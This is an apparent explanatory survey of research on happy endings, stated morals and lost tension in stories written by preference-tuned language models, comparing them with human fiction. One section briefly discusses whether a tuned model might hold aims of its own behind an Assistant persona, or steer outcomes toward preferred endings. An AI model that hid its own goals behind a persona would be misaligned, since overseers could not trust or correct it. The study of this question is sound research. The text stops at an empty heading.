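# Positivity bias and steered endings in stories written by preference-tuned language models

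## Story continuations, tuned models and the question of steering

Large language models write stories by predicting one small piece of text after another. Developers first train them on a huge body of existing writing, then tune them on judgments about which responses are better, producing the chatbots most people know. The tuned models' stories tend to have less conflict and neater resolutions than human stories and to state their morals outright, and several studies find happier endings too. It remains an open question whether a tuned model pushes a story toward a particular ending or has come to write like a more optimistic set of authors.

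One way to study the tendency is to give a model the start of a story and see where it goes. Here is an invented start:

> Nine days after the funeral, Marit found the boat's log wrapped in oilcloth behind the stove. The last entry was in Anders's handwriting. Her husband's brother had sworn he was ashore that night.

And here are two ways to go on:

> She carried it down the hill to him. Anders read the page, sat down on the step and told her all of it: the wave, the rope, how he had held on until his hands gave out. By spring they were mending nets together, and the house was loud again at supper.

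> She carried it down the hill to him. Anders read the page and put the book in the fire. "Nobody will ask," he said, and nobody did.

The opening is the prefix, and each of the other passages is a continuation. Neither continuation is a mistake, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from a single sample and needs to measure how often the model produces each kind of ending. Suppose that thirty of every hundred human writers would reconcile Marit and Anders (the figure is made up). A model that predicted those writers well would reconcile them in about thirty of a hundred samples. If it does so in seventy, its endings have shifted toward reconciliation relative to those writers. The size of the shift depends on which humans supply the baseline, since contributors to a literary magazine and members of a fan fiction site would probably reconcile the characters at different rates.

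### Three claims that are easy to run together

"AI stories are too nice" bundles at least three separate claims.

Whether an ending is happy depends on how the characters are faring when the story stops. A tidy resolution and a stated moral are features of the story's form. The first settles the central conflict, and in the second the narrator explains what the story meant. A story can have both and still end unhappily. For example, Anders could confess that he cut the rope, the police could take him away, and the narrator could add that the sea keeps no secrets.

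A story can also lose its conflict without gaining a happy ending. Marit could, for example, read the log, feel sad, put it back behind the stove and go to bed without a quarrel.

Psychologists describe emotions by valence, which is how positive or negative they are, and arousal, which is how intense they are. Terror and grief both have negative valence, but terror has much higher arousal. A model could lower a story's arousal while leaving its valence roughly unchanged, and a reader might still call the result "nice". This may happen in practice, since Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Narrative Flattening* that tuning reduced conflict and surprise while sadness and warmth stayed comparatively stable.

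### Who asks for these stories

Fiction is a large part of what some people do with chatbots. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to sort 573,453 English-language conversations with ChatGPT models and found requests for fiction in 195,271 of them, or 34%. Their definition of fiction is broad and includes roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. They checked the model against 300 conversations they had labelled by hand. In that sample, 97% of the conversations the model marked as fiction were also labelled fiction by hand, and the model identified 94% of the conversations with that label.

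The headline share has two limitations. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered between April 2023 and May 2024 through free chatbots running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both long since superseded. Also, 2% of the fiction users account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%.

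Their reading of the prompts is more relevant to endings. Users wrote long, specific requests and often asked for familiar forms, including happy endings. A model that supplies a happy ending on request is following instructions, so its story isn't evidence of a built-in lean toward happy endings. A prefix like Marit's, which contains no specific request, avoids this problem but resembles real use less closely.

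### What tuning changes

A base model is a language model before any tuning. Training adjusts it, at each position in existing text, to give a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. To write with the model, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

A base model tends to continue a document rather than answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, gave George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3, a tuned model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

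Three kinds of tuning usually come next.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on example answers. It teaches the model that the document it is now producing is a reply to a user. If the examples include stories, the model learns, one token at a time, to write more like them.

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers train a reward model to predict which ones they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people like. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability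 of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point.

SFT updates the model token by token, while preference tuning, as Lambert explains, works on the whole response. This difference matters for stories because rewarding an ending also reinforces the sentences that led to it. If raters like the version in which Marit and Anders mend nets together, training raises the probability of the entire passage, including the early sentence in which Anders sits down on the step and starts to talk. Preference tuning could therefore teach a model outcome steering, though this doesn't show that the model learned it.

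Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a check, rather than a preference judgment, to decide the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it as a final stage after SFT and preference tuning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how, on a maths problem, the model receives a reward only if its answer is correct. Marit's story has no correct answer, so RLVR in this pure form should affect endings only as a side effect.

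Real pipelines are messier than that. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document one in unusual detail, for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Several of their choices blur the neat sequence:

- The developers put instruction data into the later part of base training, so even the base model has already seen text in the style of an assistant.
- For the SFT stage of the chat model, they replaced answers by older GPT models with answers by GPT-4.1. Those examples carry the habits of a model that was itself tuned.
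- Many DPO pairs simply set a response from a large model (preferred) against one from a much smaller model (rejected). For others, a GPT model did the judging.
- The "verifiable" stage includes general chat. About 50,000 of its roughly 172,000 prompts for the chat model are of this kind, and there another language model grades the response between 0 and 1.

"Tuned on human preferences" is therefore imprecise, because in a case like this one the preferences are mostly those of other models. It also follows that a change appearing after the RLVR stage may not come from checking answers.

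This material also includes fiction. The developers relied heavily on WildChat for prompts, and in one intermediate set of 57,819 general samples they found the character Natsuki 1,284 times. They capped every character at ten.

### Simulators and agents

The best-known argument for expecting a base model to be neutral about how a story ends comes from *Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay by a pseudonymous writer on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. On this view, a base model is something like a set of physical laws for text, carrying each situation forward in the way such situations tend to go. The model can write characters who have goals without sharing those goals, and it will just as readily continue a story in which they fail, as when an ambitious villain falls through hubris because stories often go that way.

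The essay places a "virtual author" between the characters and the model. This author's intentions differ from those of the characters, so the author of Marit's story may want her to suffer. A base model has to infer the author from a three-sentence prefix that many authors could have written. Its continuations should therefore vary as those authors' continuations would, with bleak endings roughly as common.

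The argument for neutrality in *Simulators* is based on how base models are trained. The training text already exists. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, the algorithm scores them, and nothing the model outputs changes what comes later in the document. No step rewards the model for bringing about an ending, so *Simulators* sees no reason for a preference over endings to form. *Simulators* acknowledges that this assumes training did produce a predictor. It also concedes that training shapes how the model processes early tokens to help with later ones, a point the researcher Alex Turner presses in the comments. This effect is weaker than steering, because helping to predict a fixed ending does not change it.

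Oliver Habryka objected more broadly, doubting that simulation is even a good first approximation of what happens inside a language model. Rohin Shah replied that it works as a rule of thumb for predicting a model's behaviour, in which one works out what process most likely produced the text so far and then asks what that process would write next. He limited the rule to base models and agreed that it fails for models after RLHF. This limit matters here because almost everyone who reads a machine-written story is reading the output of a tuned model.

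An agent, by contrast, is described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of its actions and acting to bring about the states it prefers. A chess program, for example, picks a move for the position it leads to. An agent writing about Marit would pick the sentence about Anders sitting down on the step because it leads to the supper in spring.

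Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, propose that tuning leaves the simulator in place. The base model can play many characters, and tuning selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. They describe two opposed pictures of what might lie behind that character. In one, the underlying model has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the other, the model is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. They don't claim to know which is closer to the truth, and Anthropic's summary of the *persona selection model* lists as unresolved whether tuning adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

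### Steering, or different authors

Applied to endings, that disagreement becomes a choice between two hypotheses.

Under the outcome-steering hypothesis, the tuned model produces its text because of the ending that text leads to. If a prefix points toward grief, the model would write whatever leads the story to a happier ending.

Under the shifted author prior hypothesis, the tuned model still predicts what an author would write, but tuning has changed which authors are likely. The model would continue Marit's story as a more upbeat population of writers would, and the ending would reflect only those writers' preferences.

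A shifted prior is hard to tell apart from steering, because human authors steer too. A romance novelist knows from the first page that the couple will end up together and plans events to get them there. A good predictor of romance novelists will produce text that heads for the same ending, so signs of planning toward an ending are only weak evidence of steering. A better test is how the pull toward a happy ending responds to evidence about the author. Suppose the prefix is ten pages in the voice of a writer who is consistently harsh to the characters. A predictor with a shifted prior should stop favoring a happy ending, since those pages are strong evidence against an upbeat author, whereas a model that steers should keep working toward one.

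The distinction matters much more to someone using a model to make predictions than to someone who only wants a pleasant story. For example, a user might describe a real dispute between two relatives, sample fifty continuations and count how many end in a settlement. If tuning has shifted the prior, the count describes the wrong population, but the error should shrink as the user supplies more about the people and the source. If the model steers toward certain endings, extra detail may not help much. Its account of the middle of the dispute would also be suspect, because a model steering toward a confession from Anders will tend to portray him as someone who would confess.

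## How often tuned models end stories happily, compared with people

Most studies of this question ask a tuned model for a complete story and score it alongside human stories. In the best such count, the 2023 version of GPT-4 almost never wrote plots in which things simply get worse, while human writers did so fairly often. How strongly current models favor happy endings is much less clear, because the counts of endings are old and newer studies have mostly measured other things.

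### Film plots by people and by GPT-4

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) made that count in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* They collected plot summaries of 819 recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out well-known films that GPT-4 might have memorised. For each film, they gave GPT-4 the genre and reworded versions of the title and the first one to three sentences of the summary, then asked it for a synopsis. The narratives averaged about 700 words.

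Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis then assigned one of seven arcs to each of 440 of the narratives, with three annotators per narrative. The arcs describe how the main character's fortunes rise and fall, a scheme that goes back to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. The last column of the table shows results from a separate test, in which Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a particular arc.

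| Arc | Main character's fortunes | Ends | GPT-4's success when asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rags to Riches | Rise gradually | High | 57% |
| Man in a Hole | Start high, fall into a crisis, recover | High | 71% |
| Double Man in a Hole | Fall and recover twice | High | 54% |
| Cinderella | Rise, fall, then rise strongly | High | 33% |
| Riches to Rags | Fall gradually | Low | 33% |
| Icarus | Rise, then fall sharply | Low | 67% |
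| Oedipus | Fall, rise, then fall strongly | Low | 64% |

When GPT-4 was free to choose the story arc, two unhappy arcs, Riches to Rags and Oedipus, made up 3.0% of its plots, compared with 23.9% of human plots. Riches to Rags accounted for 1.3% of GPT-4's plots and 14.6% of the human ones, and Oedipus for 1.7% and 9.3%. Rags to Riches was more common in GPT-4's plots, at 13.0% compared with 4.4%. More than half of GPT-4's plots were Man in a Hole, which was also the most common arc in the human plots, so the model was partly exaggerating a preference that film writers already had.

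The exact percentages are uncertain because 1.3% is only a handful of narratives and the readers often disagreed about arcs (agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But random labelling mistakes would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

One of the films is *The Dark and the Wicked*, a horror film about a brother and sister who return to the family farm where their father is dying. Their mother hangs herself. A demon tricks the brother into cutting his own throat and, in the last sentence of the synopsis, takes the sister. In GPT-4's version, a brother and sister also return to a dying father, this time on a haunted ranch. They find an old diary, learn that their ancestors stole land from Native Americans, and make amends. The father's breathing steadies, the neighbours help to restore the ranch, and the film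 closes on a sunset. Given the genre label, GPT-4 included cold gusts and creaking cellar doors, but it didn't write a bleak ending.

Tian and colleagues also measured mood sentence by sentence. They had GPT-4 identify the main character and give three adjectives for that character's feelings in each sentence, such as "anxious" or "relaxed". They then used a lexicon of ratings for individual words to convert the adjectives into valence scores between 0 and 1. GPT-4's synopses scored higher than the human ones, and the gap widened from the midpoint to the end.

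The arc shares deserve more weight than this curve because human readers assigned the arcs, while GPT-4 wrote half of the texts and judged the feelings in all of them. GPT-4 may judge text in its own style to be happier than a human reader would. Plot summaries also tend to report events without feelings, so its judgments were often guesses.

Pacing could also distort the curve. The climax comes earlier in GPT-4's synopses, which leaves more sentences for the aftermath. In the ranch story it comes at sentence 22 of 31, compared with 28 of 32 in the human synopsis, and most of what follows is peace and gratitude. Two stories that end equally well could therefore show a valence gap in their second halves because one reaches its climax earlier.

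### Default endings and requested endings

A model that rarely writes unhappy endings by default may still be able to write them when asked. In an early test from 2023, described in *Journey of ChatGPT from Prompts to Stories in Games*, Taveekitworachai, Gursesli and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for 300-word stories for a fantasy role-playing game, with mages and adventurers, a mountain, a city and a kingdom. All 100 stories ended positively. When the prompt asked for a negative ending, all 100 ended negatively. When it asked for a neutral ending, 81 ended neutrally and 19 positively.

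If those labels are right, finding no exceptions in 100 stories puts the true share of other endings under that prompt below about 3%. But ChatGPT labelled the endings, and there were no human stories for comparison. Players usually win fantasy games, so human writers given the same prompt might also have ended nearly all their stories positively. The neutral stories are stronger evidence of a positive bias because every miss was labelled positive, though a grader that mistakes neutral endings for positive ones would produce the same numbers. A follow-up by the same group that year added GPT-4 and Llama 2 and again found a lean toward positive endings.

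GPT-4 followed instructions less often with film plots, producing the requested arc only 54% of the time. Tian and colleagues conclude that it struggles with negative plots, among others, but their figures give that conclusion little support. The three arcs that end low averaged 55%, and the four that end high averaged 54%. Cinderella, which ends with a strong rise, did as badly as Riches to Rags. A story that missed the requested arc could also still end unhappily, since readers easily confuse Riches to Rags with Oedipus and both end low. GPT-4 seems to have had trouble following a prescribed arc, whether it ended high or low.

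In *All Stories Are One Story* (2025), researchers also tried to prescribe the mood, by having a model write stories for game levels along a chosen emotional arc. Most points in the stories scored above neutral whichever arc they chose, and stories meant to fall steadily in mood scored fairly flat. The paper does not settle whether the story generator or the emotion classifier caused this. A classifier that scores everything as slightly cheerful would make any model look biased, so a score for machine stories means little until the same classifier has scored human ones.

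### How the characters get along

Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, ran the same classifier over model and human stories, but they measured relationships between characters rather than endings. They compared over 1,200 science-fiction stories. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote about 250, following a template that had them invent characters and plan a plot first. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and 168 remained after the researchers dropped stories with too few characters or connections.

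Nonaka and Perry turned each story into a signed character network, in which each character is a point and a line marked plus or minus joins any two characters who appear together. To set the signs, they cut the story into stretches of about 1% of its sentences and had a sentiment classifier score each stretch as positive or negative. The sign of a line depends on the average score of all the stretches the two characters share. In the happier version of Marit's story, the scene with the log would probably lower the average for Marit and Anders, and the mending of the nets would raise it.

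The models' average relationship scores ranged from 0.235 for GPT-4o mini to 0.659 for GPT-4o, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.061 for the human stories. About 83% of the relationships in a typical GPT-4o story were positive, compared with about 47% in a typical human story. The models' friendly characters also formed tighter groups, in which a character's friends tended to be friends with one another, while in the human stories the hostile relationships were more tightly knit.

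The models differed a lot from one another. GPT-4o mini was closer to the human average than to GPT-4o, which is from the same company and generation. The human stories also varied far more than any model's, so many of them must have had casts as friendly as GPT-4o mini's. A single figure for how positive "AI stories" are would hide most of this variation.

The sign reflects the mood of the passages that two characters share, which can differ from how they feel about each other. Two friends who spend a whole story escaping a flood would probably get a minus. The sign also averages over the whole story, so it reveals little about the ending. A couple who fight for fifty pages and marry on the last would look like enemies.

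### What kind of happiness

Two studies based mainly on reading the stories give a better idea of what the models' good endings consist of.

Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, gave people and models the same two-sentence openings and the instruction "Please continue the story". In both openings a human creates an artificial human, but in one the creator falls in love with it and in the other a second human does. In 2019, 250 crowdworkers responded, and in March 2023 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 40 stories each. In the models' stories, the love between human and machine seldom failed. Beguš found that GPT-4's stories followed a common outline and that their final paragraph always encouraged such love, often with a line about love knowing no boundaries. In 2024 Beguš generated 50 more stories with Llama 3 and found them almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's, including in their optimism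 about technology.

The crowdworkers wrote about grief, loneliness and violence as well as love. In one story, a recluse lives with an android for seven years and dies in his sleep. She wipes her memory and becomes nanny to his grandchildren. In another, an inventor sells his android to a lonely man for 50 million dollars, has the buyer's car sabotaged, and moves to Bermuda with the android and the money to live "happily ever after". The writer adds that the moral is not to trust the evil creator. Beguš did not count happy endings, which would require deciding whose happiness to consider. A closing message in favour of human-machine love is only indirect evidence of how the characters fare.

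Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, generated 11,800 stories with GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries, using the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story" with the nationality filled in. Most of the stories they read share a plot. The protagonist lives in or returns to a small town, finds that it has lost touch with its traditions or that a developer has plans for it, and organises a festival or another community event. The town revives and the protagonist stays. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning with "The Last Train".

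The Palestinian stories are a partial exception. In one, soldiers break up a village gathering, and the story ends with the protagonist knowing that the struggle will go on. But in another, soldiers drive villagers into a refugee camp, the villagers paint murals, protests spread around the world, and a peace agreement lets everyone go home.

Rettberg and Wigers had no matching set of human stories, but they contrast the model's stories with Norwegian folktales. The best-known ones feature Askeladden, the Ash Lad, who leaves an oppressive family, tricks his opponents and wins the princess and half the kingdom. These tales end as happily as the stories GPT-4o mini wrote for Norway, but a count of happy endings would miss a difference in where the happiness comes from. Askeladden finds it by leaving home and winning, whereas the model's protagonists return home and organise a festival.

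One reader in Tian and colleagues' study had a similar complaint about GPT-4. The reader said that characters' plans worked out and that conflicts ended through "talking it out" or some community effort, which gave nobody a chance to grow.

### Which people, and which request

The human baselines in these studies differ widely. Tian and colleagues used recent films, and Nonaka and Perry used older science fiction in which, on average, slightly more relationships were negative than positive. Beguš deliberately chose amateurs. "Most people are not professional writers," she told Jason Pohl, who wrote about the study for UC Berkeley. Rettberg and Wigers mention another possible comparison, Hallmark television films. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, which found that 40% had a heroine who returned to her small hometown. GPT-4o mini's stories might not seem unusually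 cheerful compared with those films.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) illustrates how the choice of human writers affects comparisons with models, though it measures predictability rather than mood. When models continued human stories from the same context, their text was consistently more predictable than the human author's. The gap was notably wider for stories from the *New Yorker* than for those from a second collection, Tell-Me-A-Story. Valence gaps may well be just as sensitive to the choice of writers.

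The request also affects how a story ends. A prompt for a 300-word game story "with an ending" leaves little room for trouble and asks the model to resolve the plot. A bare request for a story gives the model almost no information about which author to imitate, so it falls back on a default. None of these requests included a long prefix by a harsh author. The film synopses and Beguš's openings come closer to a prefix, but they are short, and the model was still instructed to write for a user.

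When a person and a model take turns writing a story, the model has more of someone else's text to work with, and its positive lean looks small. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), the model's turns were more positive than the human turns by 0.093, about a quarter of the typical spread between turns. The model also followed its partner's mood more closely than the partner followed the model's. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026) found an average difference in valence between partners of 0.060 in mixed pairs, 0.041 between two humans and 0.028 between two models, so some of the difference in mixed pairs would appear between any two writers. Both studies scored individual turns, and a model could write slightly more positive turns without changing how the story ends.

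### Newer models and the missing base model

No one seems to have published a count like Tian and colleagues' for a model released in 2025 or 2026. A survey from February 2026, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, still cites them for the claim that machine stories cluster at high valence. It also describes a 2026 study in which ChatGPT and Gemini, writing about noncitizens, defaulted to a hero's journey with positive feeling and economic success and gave little attention to trauma. That suggests the tendency persisted after GPT-4, at least for one subject, but it doesn't provide a rate of happy endings. Among related work, *StoryScope* (2026) examines how stories resolve and explain their themes, and *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension.

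A new count of endings that compared only tuned models with people would not show why the models favor happy endings. GPT-4 differs from a film writer in what it has read, how OpenAI tuned it and what the prompt asked for, and the arc shares reflect all three differences. Taveekitworachai and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was the alignment process or training text in which most stories already end well. If it were the training text, the base model would favor happy endings about as much as the tuned one. Giving a base model and its tuned version the same openings would test this directly.

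## Stated morals, tidy resolutions and lost tension

Recent studies of story structure find that models resolve and explain their stories more than human writers do. This evidence is newer and much larger than the evidence on happy endings. However, a resolved story can still be sad, as examples in some of these studies show.

### Six versions of each story

*StoryScope* is the largest of these studies. It took 10,272 human short stories from Books3, a collection of published books, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a prompt for each one that could have produced it. Five models were then given every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. After 24 refusals, there were 61,608 stories, including the human originals, averaging about 4,750 words.

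There were too many stories to label by hand, so the researchers used language models for most of the work. GPT-5.1 turned 600 of the stories into structured outlines, compared the six versions written for each prompt, and proposed questions that would distinguish them. Using outlines focused the comparison on plot and character instead of prose style. The researchers then merged near-duplicates, leaving 304 questions, which they call features. Gemini 3 Flash read every story and answered all 304 questions about it.

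These are the differences most relevant to endings, with the AI figures averaged over the five models:

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments explicitly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution comes through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

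About half of the human narrators also comment on the theme, so stating a moral is a common human habit that the models exaggerate. Writing stories without subplots is another.

A story that resolves through acceptance need not end happily. Suppose Marit never learns what happened on the boat, and one morning finds that she can live without knowing. Her husband is still dead and Anders may have killed him. The conflict has ended only in her mind, and readers might disagree about whether that ending is peaceful or bleak.

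The study's published table is no evidence that current models favor happy endings, because none of its features measures whether the ending is happy. The table covers only the thirty "core" features that best separate people from models. A feature qualified only if the two groups differed clearly and the five models were fairly similar to one another. A question about happiness could therefore be missing because GPT-5.1 never proposed it or because the answers didn't differ enough.

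The differences between models are another reason not to equate tidiness with cheerfulness. Gemini had the tidiest endings of the five and the longest wind-downs after the climax, but it also had the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories tagged as bleak and oppressive. GPT-5.4 tended to leave reconciliations partial or ambiguous, and it subverted expectations more often than the other models. If GPT-5.4 wrote about Marit and Anders, they might well end up at the same table without having forgiven each other.

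The 88% figure has two limitations. It describes settings, and a grim setting can lead to a warm ending, as it did in GPT-4's haunted-ranch film. Gemini 3 Flash also tagged its own stories along with all the others. Still, positivity bias alone would not easily explain why a model set its stories in oppressive places so often.

### Protagonists with nothing left to settle

A smaller study that looked only at main characters reached a similar result. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum for short fiction, 50 each of domestic fiction, romance, suspense, and science fiction or fantasy. They used Meta's Llama-70B to write a prompt from each story, then used eight models from the GPT, Llama, Phi and Mistral families to generate 4,400 stories from those prompts.

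The researchers, most of them at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, sorted each protagonist using eight pairs of opposites from literary theory. In one pair, a character is closed if the story settles all the questions about them, and open if important parts of their fate or choices remain uncertain. Most protagonists in the human-written stories were open, while most in the AI-written stories were closed. On each of the other seven pairs, the majority fell on the same side in both groups.

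The models' protagonists were also more likely to change during the story, to follow a recognisable type and to stand for an idea. Brei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such characters help convey a moral lesson, which would fit the explicit themes in *StoryScope*.

The paper's example of a closed character is Fred Weasley from the Harry Potter books, who dies with no major questions about him left unanswered. Its example of an open character is Draco Malfoy, who survives with unclear morals and an undefined future. A model could therefore write closed protagonists whose stories end in death.

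The size of the difference is uncertain because Llama-70B, which classified the characters, often missed closure. In a test set of 100 stories, human annotators marked 41% of the protagonists as closed, while Llama-70B marked only 25%. If it made the same mistake in the main study, both groups contain more closed characters than reported, and open characters may be a smaller majority in the human stories, or not a majority at all. The human stories would still have a larger share of open characters than the AI stories unless Llama-70B missed closure much more often in the human ones.

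Closure also varied between attempts, with repeated runs all producing the same closure label for only 3% of the prompts, the lowest figure for any of the eight pairs. Labeling errors probably explain some of this variation, but it suggests that these models give their protagonists closure only some of the time, even when the prompt is the same. Larger models gave their characters closure about as often as smaller ones, though the largest open model in the study has 70 billion parameters and all eight models are well behind those of late 2026.

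### Guessing the ending

A story can also lose its tension long before it reaches the final paragraph. *Spoiler Alert* measures this with a metric called 100-Endings. At each point in a story, a forecasting model (Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba) reads the text so far and describes how the story will end. It does this 100 times independently. A second, smaller Qwen model compares each prediction with what actually happens and answers yes or no. The score at that point is the no-rate:

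no-rate = number of predictions that miss ÷ 100

This example uses invented numbers for the version of Marit's story in which Anders burns the logbook and nobody ever asks. After the opening, 6 of the 100 predictions match the real continuation, so 94 miss and the no-rate is 0.94. After Anders reads the page, 15 match and the no-rate is 0.85. Once the logbook is in the fire, 70 match and the no-rate drops to 0.30. The story's average is (0.94 + 0.85 + 0.30) ÷ 3, or about 0.70. A real story has dozens or hundreds of such points, and the researchers use those between 10% and 99% of the way through.

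They also report the late no-rate and peak retention. The late no-rate is the average no-rate over the points at which the reader has seen at least 80% of the story. Peak retention measures how well uncertainty lasts after its peak. If the no-rate peaks at 0.80 and its lowest value over the next ten points is 0.40, peak retention is 50%.

The researchers compared fiction from the *New Yorker*, two collections of amateur stories, and stories by the ten models then leading EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark. The last column gives the score from the benchmark's AI judge, on a scale of 0 to 100.

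| Stories | Average no-rate | Late no-rate | Peak retained | AI judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% | 45.8 |
| Top ten models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% | 81.9 |

Averaged over their full length, the models' stories are only slightly more predictable than the amateurs', but the gap widens near the end. Predictions made after at least four-fifths of the story are wrong about 61% of the time for *New Yorker* stories, compared with about 22% for the models' stories.

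One benchmark prompt specifies a story about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a small Welsh bookshop, with an unimpressed owner and a quiet, ambiguous ending. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's version, the two spar until the owner invites him into the back room for tea, 64% of the way through. The forecaster mostly predicts the rest, in which they talk honestly about his father, she pours the tea, and neither is in a hurry for him to leave.

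The researchers compared this with John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", in which a married man walks a woman home and goes up to see her apartment, but nothing happens between them. After 91% of the story, 45 of the 100 predictions were still wrong, because an affair remained possible almost until the last line.

### Predictable and unhappy

The no-rate doesn't measure whether an ending is good or bad for the characters. A tragedy that reveals its hero's death on the first page could score close to zero, while a happy ending that depends on an unexpected rescue could score very high.

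In the study's small test with human readers, four of the five gave their lowest rating for tension to an AI-written story about Sisyphus, the figure from Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill forever. One explained that it was "evident that Sisyphus will continue to roll the boulder". The ending was very predictable, though few people would call it happy.

Happiness may still affect the score indirectly. Under its printed instructions, the judge should accept a prediction if the broad direction is right, and a matching emotional arc can be enough. So if the forecaster predicts quiet warmth and the model's story ends that way, the judge may count a match even though the events differ. The paper's main text describes a much stricter standard, under which vague similarity isn't enough. If the judge followed the looser printed instructions, a low no-rate could partly mean that the story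 ended in the usual mood.

### Does the score measure tension?

The human evidence for the metric is thin. Five humanities academics rated six stories for tension on a scale of 1 to 5. Stories with higher no-rates tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. With only six stories, this correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), as the researchers acknowledge.

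In a second task, three of the readers judged whether 600 predicted endings matched the real continuations, with two readers for each ending. Pairs of readers agreed 70.5% of the time. When both readers agreed, the AI judge gave the same answer in 68.3% of cases, which is respectable given how often people disagree on this task. But the judge did worst on the last third of each story, where the readers agreed with one another most. The most striking number in the table comes from that third.

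A bigger problem is that models wrote all six stories the readers saw, so the readers can't confirm that *New Yorker* fiction is harder to predict than AI fiction. The forecaster, Qwen, is a tuned model prompted as a chatbot. If tuned models share a stock of endings, Qwen will guess another model's ending more easily than a human author's, whether or not a person would. The researchers used Qwen only for evaluation, so it never had to guess its own endings, but it did have to guess those of similar models. They also showed that its predictions were about equally varied for both kinds of story, so it wasn't simply guessing more wildly for the *New Yorker* stories.

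Length also accounts for part of the late gap. The *New Yorker* stories averaged about 3,400 words and the models' about 1,400. Among stories of roughly 1,100 to 1,800 words, the late no-rate was 0.325 for the *New Yorker*, 0.222 for the models and 0.202 for the StoryStar amateurs. In the next band, up to about 3,100 words, it was 0.551 for the *New Yorker* and 0.295 for the models. So the models seem to give away their endings earlier than professional authors, but the overall figures probably overstate the difference. Compared with amateurs writing at the same length, the difference is sometimes small or absent.

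Early resolution also looks like a default that a plan can change. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a detailed outline that specified what each scene should reveal or withhold, its late no-rate rose from 0.137 to 0.340. But the researchers also used the human readers' verdicts to estimate no-rates for the stories in the reading test, and by this estimate the planned stories were more predictable than the unplanned ones, the reverse of the AI judge's order. The estimate rests on very few stories, but it casts some doubt on such gains and leaves the effect of planning on real readers unknown.

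### The judge that preferred the models

EQ-Bench, which uses Claude Sonnet 4 to score stories on 22 criteria, rated the top models above the *New Yorker* (last column of the table). GPT-5.2 scored 83.8 and kept its lead when the researchers compared only stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words. The judge scored professional writers above amateurs, but it scored the top models above both.

The researchers think it implausible that a model writing in one pass has surpassed authors who revise for months and whose stories the magazine's editors then accept. They conclude that the rubric is missing something, a large part of which is tension. None of the 22 criteria measures tension directly. Eight come close, including reader engagement, emotional complexity and a penalty for unsurprising stories. GPT-5.2 also beat the *New Yorker* on the average of those eight, by 83.9 to 78.4.

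One of the eight is a penalty for "Incongruent Ending Positivity", meaning a cheerful ending that doesn't fit the story. Its inclusion suggests that the fault was considered common. On this criterion, the judge scored the *New Yorker* well above the amateur collections. The paper doesn't report the models' scores on it separately, so we can't tell from the paper whether the judge detects the fault in their stories.

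The argument is partly circular. The researchers treat the *New Yorker* as the gold standard, reject the rubric for ranking it below the models, and accept 100-Endings partly because that measure ranks the magazine first. A reader who enjoys clear, well-resolved stories might side with Claude Sonnet 4. More narrowly, the comparison does show that a story can give away its ending early and still get an excellent score from an AI judge.

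### Prompts made from the answers

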